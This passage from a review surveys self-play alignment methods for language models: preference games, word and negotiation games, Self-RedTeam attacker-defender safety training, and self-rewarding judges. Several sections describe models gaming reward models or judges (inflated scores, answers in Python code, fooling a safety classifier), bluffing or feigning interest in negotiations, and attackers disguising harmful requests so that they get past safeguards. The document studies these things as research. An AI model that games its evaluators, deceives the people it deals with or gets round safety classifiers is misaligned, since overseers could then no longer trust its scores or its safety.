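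But the equilibrium policy doesn't give each reply in proportion to how many people favour it. Suppose 40% of raters rank the replies candid, flattering, questioning; 20% rank them flattering, questioning, candid; and 40% rank them questioning, candid, flattering. Candid then beats flattering 80% of the time, flattering beats questioning 60% of the time, and questioning beats candid 60% of the time. At equilibrium, the policy gives the candid reply 20% of the time, the flattering reply 20% and the questioning reply 60%. The questioning reply therefore appears three times as often as the candid one, although each is the first choice of 40% of raters.

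Now suppose there is no cycle, and the candid reply beats each of the others 60% of the time. An opponent that uses the other replies a fraction $q$ of the time wins only $0.5 - 0.1q$ of comparisons against a policy that is always candid. The only equilibrium is to be candid every time, and it would be the same with a majority of 51% or 99%. The 40% who disagreed in each comparison therefore have no effect on the output. With SPIN, if 40% of demonstrators had written something other than the candid reply, the model would have learned to do so 40% of the time.

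Liu and colleagues show that the equilibrium plays only one answer whenever that answer beats every other by a majority and there are no ties. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the equilibrium plays only the fourth. They also prove that an outright winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, and conclude that the game will usually preserve minority preferences. This proof uses the same random rankings as the result about cycles, so it has the same weakness. In a very large population with unequal weights, the answer with the highest weight would beat all the others. One advantage of the game is that it always finds an outright winner if there is one, whereas a policy trained on a reward model may settle on a different answer.

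A KL penalty of strength $\tau$ keeps some of the other replies. If the reference model gives each reply a third of the time and $\tau$ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives the candid reply 57.6% of the time and each of the other two 21.2%. With $\tau$ at 0.01, it gives the candid reply more than 99.9% of the time. How much of the minority's view remains in the replies therefore depends on $\tau$ and the reference model, as well as on how many people hold that view.

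### Self-play preference optimisation

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Probabilistic Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced the best-known version for language models, SPPO. In each round, the probability of an answer is multiplied by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t|x)\big).$$

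A larger $\eta$ means a bigger step. In the example with a 60% majority, the candid reply's win rate is always 0.1 higher than that of either alternative. With $\eta = 5$, each round multiplies its odds against each of them by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. Its share starts at a third and rises to 45% after one round, 86% after five and 99% after ten.

When preferences form a cycle, the update behaves differently. Suppose the policy is candid 50% of the time, flatters 30% of the time and asks questions 20% of the time, and each majority is 60% as before. The win rates against this mixture are 0.51, 0.47 and 0.52. One round with $\eta = 5$ changes the shares to 52.3%, 25.7% and 22.0%. The candid reply was already above its equilibrium share of one third, but it becomes more common because it beats flattery, which is still frequent. Questions also become more common and will eventually reduce the candid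 share. The policy circles the equilibrium and, with steps of a fixed size, drifts further away from it.

The convergence theorem for SPPO guarantees that the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds gets within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the equilibrium if the step size shrinks as $T$ grows. Wu and colleagues instead used the last policy, after three rounds of training.

In practice, SPPO draws several answers from the current policy, has the preference model compare them, and reduces the squared error

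$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t|x) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat P$ is the answer's average win rate against the sample. An answer that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability. Because each answer has its own target, the loss discourages the failure that later researchers found in SPIN, where the gap between two answers widened while both became less likely.

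The 2024 experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used about 60,000 prompts, split evenly across three rounds. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used the answers with the highest and lowest scores. The final model was then tested on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's own. After an adjustment for the judge's bias toward long answers, the final model's win rate was 28.53%, more than 11 points above the starting model's. Repeated rounds of DPO reached 26.39% at best.

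These were strong results for a small model at the time, but they are weak evidence about the equilibrium. The researchers set $\eta$ to 1,000, so the target probability for an answer with a 60% win rate was $e^{100}$ times its old probability. Training was short and used a low learning rate, so it presumably stopped far short of that target.

### Reaching the equilibrium

A developer wants to deploy one model, not an average of all the models from training. Munos and colleagues addressed this with Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. On a summarisation task judged by the language model PaLM 2, their best version beat a model trained by RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play beat the RLHF model in 48.9%, and training only against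 the starting model did so in 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that the RLHF model learned from a different kind of preference model, so the test does not show which approach is better.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that the penalty moves the equilibrium away from the one that people's preferences imply. Their method approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats. They prove that the successive policies converge to the equilibrium of the original game.

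Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts for three rounds. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's in 51.8% of comparisons after the first round and 79.5% after the third. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. A version trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1%. They conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent, which fits the poor result that Munos and colleagues got by training only against the starting model. Gains in general ability were much smaller. A Llama model's average on six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95 in four rounds.

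Moving the reference solves the convergence problem but removes the protection that the penalty gave to minority views. In the majority example with $\tau = 0.1$, the first penalised game makes the candid reply 57.6% likely. Using that policy as the new reference raises the probability to 78.7% in the second game, and updating the reference again raises it to 90.9% in the third. The probability is approaching 100%, its value at the original equilibrium. In this example, that equilibrium ignores everyone outside the majority, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the one that reflects true human preferences.

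### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

The examples so far have taken the win rates as given. In real training, a preference model estimates them, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that these estimates can destabilise SPPO. When a policy writes two answers that mean almost the same thing, a well-calibrated judge should put each one's chance of winning near 50%. The preference model PairRM often rated one of them almost certain to win. SPPO then trains the policy hard to separate answers that hardly differ, and the policy's performance can fall in later rounds.

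Their method, S-SPPO, measures the similarity $S$ of the two answers with a separate text encoder and shrinks the verdict accordingly:

$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\left(P - \tfrac12\right).$$

If two answers have a similarity of 0.95 and the preference model gives one of them a 90% chance of winning, the corrected figure is 52%. A second term in the loss pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart so that it can still distinguish them. The corrected win rates still add up to 1, so the game still has an equilibrium, but it is now based on the corrected preferences. A Llama-3-8B model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.46% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

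For questions about values, the correction could remove verdicts that should be kept. "Your book is ready for publishers" and "Your book is not ready for publishers" differ by one word, so an encoder may well rate them as similar. The correction would then give little weight to the preference between them, although that preference is the one that matters to the friend.

A preference model's judgments are also less useful for training on some prompts than on others. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) called a prompt hard if a reward model gave low scores to all of a model's answers. One Llama-based model reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.23% after training on the hardest quarter of prompts, compared with 29.53% after training on the same number of easier ones. A stronger Llama model showed almost no difference.

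### Direct Nash optimisation, tested again

Rosset and colleagues proposed direct Nash optimisation (DNO) in 2024. In theory it makes the same exponential update as SPPO, but it fits the difference between two answers' win rates rather than each win rate separately. The version used in practice is simpler. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and reported their 2024 runs in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026).

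In each round of Tsai and colleagues' main runs, the model wrote five answers to a prompt and GPT-4o supplied a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6. A winner needed at least 5 points, and a loser usually had to score at least two points lower. The model trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. Ratings on a single scale put the answers to a prompt in order, so this procedure can't represent a cycle among them. Researchers had replaced reward models with a game because a game can represent such cycles, but Tsai and colleagues confirm that they never tested cyclic preferences.

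After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The average answer also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

One comparison tests whether it helps to let the model's own answer win. Tsai and colleagues ran a variant that always counted GPT-4o's answer as the winner, as SPIN does with its demonstrations. After adjustment for length, it scored 35.2%, against 43.9% for the full method in the same set of runs. By the third round of the main Llama run, GPT-4o was rating the model's answers slightly above its own on average, so always counting its own answer as the winner would have reversed many of its judgments. Without the length adjustment, the two variants scored about the same, at 42.0% and 41.8%. The benefit therefore depends on an adjustment that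 nobody has validated for answers this long.

GPT-4o was also the opponent and the final judge in this test, and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model sounding more like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating instead, the smaller Llama model kept 62% of its gain, but GPT-4o still judged the result. Each configuration ran only once.

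### The preferences behind the equilibrium

A program can score any number of Go games from the rules with almost no computation. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that in a preference game, the payoff comes only from costly queries about which answer is better. Developers therefore train a preference model once, or pick an existing language model, and use it to judge every round. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to a population of opponents and report better results when annotators disagree, but their method still needs a preference model to score every match.

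Most of the final tests used language models as judges too:

| Experiment | What decided comparisons in training | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, 2023 | A trained preference model | PaLM 2 |
| SPPO, 2024 | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo, plus benchmarks |
| Magnetic preference optimisation, 2025 | A trained preference model | GPT-4o and a published safety scorer, plus benchmarks |
| Direct Nash optimisation, rerun published in 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

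Like SPIN's demonstrations, a preference model from outside the policy can reverse the policy's own ranking of responses, for better or worse. The minimax theorem holds either way, because it guarantees only that no other policy beats the resulting one according to that preference model.

A small error in the preference model can have a large effect on the policy. Munos and colleagues criticise reward models because a slight change in the population can switch the output from one answer to another. Without a KL penalty, the preference game has the same problem whenever one answer beats all the others. Suppose 52% of people prefer a candid reply to a flattering one, but the preference model estimates 48%. If those are the only two replies, the equilibrium under people's real preferences is to always give the candid one, but training aims for a policy that always gives the flattering one. More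 rounds of self-play would bring the policy closer to that wrong answer. Only new human comparisons, which self-play doesn't produce, could correct the estimate.

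## What do language games and attacker-defender games teach a model?

Developers can avoid a preference model's errors by choosing games that a program can score, such as certain word games and card games. Researchers hope that a model trained on these games will learn skills that are useful in other tasks.

### Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-player game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender tries to work out the word and can end the game by announcing a guess, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. If nobody has won after five turns, the game is a tie. A program can decide the result by searching the conversation for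 the word.

The open models in the experiment couldn't follow these rules reliably, so they first learned to imitate GPT-4's games on 30,000 words. Each model then played both roles against a copy of itself for three rounds. Training raised the probability of the winner's moves and ignored the loser's. It also mixed in ordinary instruction data to protect the model's general ability. This table shows the average (a geometric mean) over eight tests, mostly of reasoning:

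| Stage of training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both include the instruction data. In that comparison, self-play adds about one point. After self-play on 20 Questions or Guess-My-City, two guessing games without an adversary, the LLaMA model scored below its original level.

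None of the eight tests measured the models' values, although the attacker's role gives some reason to measure them. An attacker wins by getting the other player to make a mistake without noticing it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their models learned to cheat or bluff, and they advise developers to check.

### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which role it has. Each side receives a reward only when the game ends: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

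Some roles are easier than others. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, for example. The method therefore subtracts a running average $b_{G,p}$ of past results in game $G$ and role $p$ from the player's reward $R_p$:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

A win in the easier role earns less credit than a win in the harder one. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only their moves, and their scores on reasoning tests fell.

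With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although training included no mathematics problems. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7. The gains were much smaller for models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9 to 25.9, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason went from 60.4 to 61.8. Much of the base model's gain may therefore come from reasoning habits that other kinds of training also produce.

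Some of the reasoning habits a model shows in games also appear in its solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 labelled the reasoning in transcripts of both. Late in the model's training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

A matched opponent was important here, as it was in Go. A model trained against a fixed Gemini model went from losing every game to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% and the reasoning scores kept rising.

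Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test values either, but one of their results bears on honesty. They tested the trained model on games it had not practised, and in one of them, Truth and Deception, its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. They rightly count this as a transfer of strategic skill. A developer who wanted an honest model would also need to know how much of that skill lies in deceiving and how much in detecting deception, which can't be determined from the win rate.

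### Bargaining with people

Negotiation has a score too, but a good result depends on whether the other side understands the messages and how it reacts. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. The players chat, and then each separately records who gets what. If the records conflict, both score zero.

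The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 human dialogues. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it in conversations with a copy of itself. They had to keep the copy fixed because updating both players made the messages drift away from human language. They also returned to imitating human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

Their strongest version also planned ahead. It drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score. Against the imitation model, it averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2, and 94.4% of games ended in a deal. Against humans, only 57.2% of games ended in a deal, and it averaged 4.6 points, about the same as the imitation model's 4.7. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept repeating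 the same demand. Training had rewarded stubbornness because the simulated partner gave in more easily than people did.

Although nobody had programmed the tactic, the models also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them and give them up later as a concession. In one game, only the two hats had any value to the model. It first asked for everything except the ball, then accepted just the hats and scored the full 10 points.

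Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to this game with GPT-3.5 and varied how far the players' interests conflicted. If the first player's items are worth $X$ to that player and the second player's items are worth $Y$ to the second, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the game is fully cooperative, with $\lambda = 0$ each player counts only its own items, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores.

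| Average score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with a copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with humans | 4.6 | 11.6 (best round) |
| Own items only, with a copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Own items only, with humans | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The gains carried over to humans this time, even though training included no human dialogues. But the model had mainly learned to complete the game. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with itself in 6.8% of games, and afterwards in over 90%. In the version where each player counted only its own items, scores against humans did not improve from round to round in games that ended in a deal.

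The model also became more truthful in a narrow sense. GPT-4 flagged messages that misstated the player's values, made impossible offers or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share it flagged fell from 27% to 6% in one version and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. The scoring can explain both this drop and the feigned interest from 2017, though they look like opposites, because a player may get a better deal by pretending to want a real book but ruins the deal by inventing a hat that doesn't exist.

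### Two conventions with the same payoff

In the zero-sum version, each player was supposed to end by writing down the items it would receive, but over several rounds of training the model came to write down what the other player should receive. Two copies with this habit could still reach valid agreements, but in preliminary tests with humans, the model failed to reach agreement in roughly 95% of games.

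Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players have agreed that A takes the books and B takes the rest. The rule requires the two proposals to add up to all the items:

| What each player writes down | A's proposal | B's proposal | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write their own share | 3 books | 2 hats, 1 ball | Yes |
| Both write the other's share | 2 hats, 1 ball | 3 books | Yes |
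| A writes its own share, B writes the other's | 3 books | 3 books | No |

The software treats every proposal as the writer's own share, so in the second row the items go to the wrong players. In a zero-sum game, this doesn't change the players' average score, which is zero whatever they agree to. The rule penalizes a mismatch between the two habits but gives players no reason to prefer the human one.

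The point extends to anything the players say to each other, because any swap of meanings that both players share leaves the payoffs unchanged. If two copies swapped "yes" and "no", for example, they would reach the same deals and earn the same points. Human conventions survive in self-play because the model starts with them, and because developers add imitation steps or a KL penalty to keep them. Liao, Tomlin and Klein suggest that their model did not drift in the other versions of the game either because it had too few rounds, or because a model trained on text from many people already behaves somewhat like a varied population.

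A good reply about the friend's novel depends on conventions of this kind. Two copies of a model could come to use "promising" for books that no publisher would take. They would get full marks in a game scored on how well they understood each other, but the friend would take the word in its usual sense and send the book to publishers.

### An attacker and a defender in one model

Safety training also lacks a rule for deciding who won, so the usual substitute is a *safety classifier*, a model trained to label requests and answers as harmful or harmless. Developers normally collect attacks that get past a model's safeguards and then train the model to resist them, but attackers may have found new ones by the time this training is done.

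In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender together. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles in turn. The attacker receives a plain request, harmful half the time, and rewrites it to make a harmful request look innocent or a benign one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Each side can reason in private before it writes.

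A classifier called WildGuard then supplies three labels: whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones, and loses them for doing the reverse. If harm counts for 2 points and refusal for 1, the scores are:

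| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +3 |
| Harmful | Answers without harmful content | +1 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful content | −3 |
| Benign | Helps | +3 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 |
| Benign | Gives harmful content | −1 |

The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can also win points by getting the defender to refuse a benign request. This discourages the defender from refusing everything. The weights on harm and refusal matter because, if they were equal, giving harmful content in reply to a benign request would score the same as refusing the request.

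Both players earn extra points for using the required format. The attacker also earns points for keeping a harmful request harmful and a benign one benign. Without those points, the mix of requests could shift until the defender saw mostly one kind.

### What the equilibrium result guarantees

If $y_A$ is the attacker's request, $y_D$ the defender's answer and $r_\phi$ the score from the classifier, the idealised game is

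$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(y_A, y_D)\right].$$

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every possible request is safe. They assume that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0 and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If it gave an unsafe answer to some request, an attacker could lower that average to −1 by sending only that request. The attacker would then gain by switching, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

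The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each request, but language models usually sample their answers. For a model that samples, the same argument shows only that the *average* score on each request is at least 0. A defender could meet that condition while giving unsafe answers half the time, if those answers scored −1 and the rest scored +1.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, as the paper notes. KataGo's weaknesses show that a strong self-play program can still be far from equilibrium.

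In this theorem, "safe" means safe according to the classifier $r_\phi$. An equilibrium defender could give a harmful answer every time if the classifier failed to recognise that type of answer as harmful. If the classifier labelled ordinary questions about contraception as harmful, training would teach the model to refuse them.

### What the safety training changed

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models. The results for two of them show both the gains and the costs:

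| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded (WildJailbreak) | 74.2% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeeded (WildGuardTest) | 16.9% | 8.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Disguised benign requests answered | 99.2% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o in general chat | 36.9% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 21.4% |

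The chat scores held up because the researchers also trained the models on their own earlier answers to harmless prompts. Without this training, the game reward still made the Qwen model safer, but its win rate in general chat dropped to 21.0%.

Self-play did better than training on a fixed set of attacks. A Qwen model trained only as a defender, with the same extra chat data, complied with 50.5% of the disguised WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2% for the self-play version. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of difference in meaning.

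Attacks from outside the game were harder to stop. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded in 76% of attempts against the original Qwen model and 66% after training. Each Self-RedTeam game consists of one request and one answer, so training never covered multi-turn attacks.

A defender could have learned to fool WildGuard instead of becoming safer. To check, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it mostly with WildGuard. This model did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures. Tests with other judges also showed gains, so the models are unlikely to have just exploited one classifier's quirks. These comparisons would not reveal errors that all the judges share.

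The method can reverse a preference that the model started with. One of the five models, a version of Llama stripped of its safety training, complied with 99.1% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. After training it complied with 24.0%, though it also answered only 80.6% of the benign ones. By the working test for entrenchment, the model did move towards an outside standard, a common view of what counts as harmful.

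But the standard covers only part of what people mean by good values. Both replies to the novelist are harmless answers to a benign request, so the defender earns the same score for each, and the game would not make a flattering model more candid.

### Games in which one player sets the tasks

The attacker in Self-RedTeam sets problems for the defender, and other methods apply this idea to requests of every kind. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides training between a *creator*, which writes prompts, and a *solver*, which answers them. A reward model replaces the win condition. The method, called eva, trains only the solver. To create prompts, it measures how useful each existing prompt is, picks useful ones more often, and has a language model rewrite them into new variants.

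In theory, the creator should look for high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the solver's current reward. Nobody knows the best achievable reward, so eva samples several answers and uses the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The solver then trains on the best answer as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* has a single model play both parts, here called challenger and solver. In its simplest form the game is zero-sum: the solver tries to raise the reward and the challenger writes prompts that lower the solver's average. An invented example shows how the two rules differ:

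| Prompt | Rewards of four answers | Average | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Impossible | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Reward model overrates one odd answer | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

A challenger that minimises the average picks the impossible prompt, like the player in Noam Brown's example who sets 30-digit multiplications. The prompts in the *Language Self-Play* experiment moved in that direction. After 500 steps, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and after 1,500 it generated a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. Choosing by the gap avoids impossible prompts, but it favours the last row of the table, where the gap comes from the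 reward model's mistake. The solver would then train on the overrated answer as the preferred one.

In its main experiment, eva raised the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 51.6% to 60.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions with answers judged by GPT-4. Training on new human-written prompts gave 59.8%. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from more varied prompts and the rest from choosing which prompts to rewrite. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. Ye and colleagues also found that better reward models led to larger gains. The creator can find prompts that expose a weakness in the solver, but the reward model still determines what counts as a weakness.

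*Language Self-Play* reports that in some runs with one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not the user had asked for a program. The reward model gave these answers high scores. The KL penalty, which was meant to keep the challenger from writing meaningless prompts, did not prevent this.

To fix this, the researchers had a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7, and they added the rating to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer zero-sum, since both players gained from a clear request with a helpful answer. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The seven rating criteria include whether the task is clear, whether the answer covers it, and whether the user would like the answer's style. No criterion covers whether the answer is true, so a well-written flattering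 reply to the novelist could earn all seven points.

With GPT-4o as judge, the version with the quality rating won 40.6% of comparisons against the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model, and the zero-sum version won 40.1%. Ties were counted separately, so an unchanged model would have won about a third. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts won 40.9%, so the method worked almost as well without a dataset of prompts.

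Another way to keep the tasks sensible is to take them from existing documents. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), *SPICE* rewards the challenger for questions on which the solver's answers vary by a set amount, which excludes questions that are too easy or too hard. The source text guides the challenger and supplies the correct answer. This works for facts found in documents, but writers disagree about honesty and kindness, so their texts don't supply a single correct answer on those subjects.

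### Explanations that a verifier can check

A *prover-verifier game* trains a model to show its work. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier, often a weaker model, decides whether to accept it. If training also includes provers that try to pass off wrong solutions as correct, the verifier has to become harder to fool, and an honest prover has to write solutions that are easy to follow. Liu, Yu and colleagues mention a 2024 version in which Kirchner and colleagues used adversarial training to make a model's output more legible.

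Checkable explanations would help with some questions about values. A model that advises the novelist to wait could list its reasons, and a verifier could confirm that the plot stalls in chapter nine. The verifier can't look up whether that matters more than the friend's hopes. Training debaters before a judge raises a similar problem.

The players in these games search hard for failures, but only those the scoring can detect. Suppose the attacker in Self-RedTeam gets the defender to produce a harmful answer that WildGuard labels harmless. This discovery would be very valuable to someone trying to make the model safer, but the game counts it as a win for the defender, and training makes the attacker less likely to try that attack again.

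## Can a model be its own judge?

A model can score its own answers. This can help because judging an answer can be easier than writing a good one. A model that flatters a novelist may still rate a candid reply higher when shown both replies. Training on those ratings would bring its replies into line with its judgment. But if it rates the flattering reply higher, the same training would make it flatter more.

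### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B. They started with human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations and ratings. They trained the model to follow instructions on about 3,200 highly rated human answers, and to judge on another 1,630 examples. To make the judging examples, they had an early version of the model score human answers and explain its scores, then kept only the evaluations that ranked the answers as people had.

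The self-rewarding loop then has five steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the method averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

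The researchers wrote the scoring rubric. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert insight. None of the points is for candour, so a flattering reply that discussed the novel in detail could earn all five.

| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
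| Average length of those answers, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

Iteration 1 is ordinary fine-tuning on the human data, so the model learned from its own scores only twice. Its final win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 and an early GPT-4, which was impressive in January 2024. GPT-4 judged these comparisons without adjusting for the length of the answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later versions. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had.

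The rise in agreement with human rankings is the best evidence that the model became a better judge, because those rankings came from outside the self-training loop. But most of its judging ability came from people. Before it was trained on the judging examples, the model agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3.

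The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6% when the model had to choose one of five descriptions instead of adding up points. Yuan and colleagues did not test the model's safety and left open whether it could learn to exploit its own scoring.

A model trained this way also has a second judge, DPO's implicit reward, which is higher for answers that training has made more likely. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared this reward with the model's written verdicts. In a self-rewarding Mistral model, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, roughly the rate expected by chance.

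Their remedy trains the two judges to agree and to be confident, and runs DPO only on the pairs where they agree. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 14%. But two judges can agree on the wrong answer. In this method, one judge's verdict influences the other only if its confidence is above a threshold, so a confident preference for flattery would override a hesitant preference for candour.

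### Judging the judgments

After the human examples, self-rewarding does not directly train the model to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that training by having the model compare its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer 11 times. The method picks the answer whose scores vary most. It then shows the model pairs of judgments of that answer, in both orders, and asks which judgment follows the rubric better. DPO trains the model on the best and worst judgments as well as the best and worst answers.

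After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same limits on length reached 35.5%. SPPO, which uses an external preference model, reached 38.8% with a similar Llama model, so a self-judge can match an external one on this kind of test.

But the model became more biased when comparing judgments. After one round of training, it chose the judgment that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one it saw first 88% of the time, up from 48%. Two rounds of training on these choices raised the average score it gave a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

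If inflation raised every score equally, the ranking would not change. But near the top of a five-point scale, good and bad answers get almost the same score, so the loop runs out of useful pairs. The judge was trained only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

The extra level can correct a judge that misapplies the rubric. If the judge called a reply to the novelist "comprehensive" even though the reply never said whether the book was ready, the model could notice the mistake on a second reading. It would not notice that the rubric omits candour, because it compares the judgments using the same rubric. Further levels would have the same limitation unless someone brought in a standard from outside. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) surveyed this research in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* and concluded that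 stacked model judges share similar biases and mostly check consistency rather than truth.

### A judge with written principles

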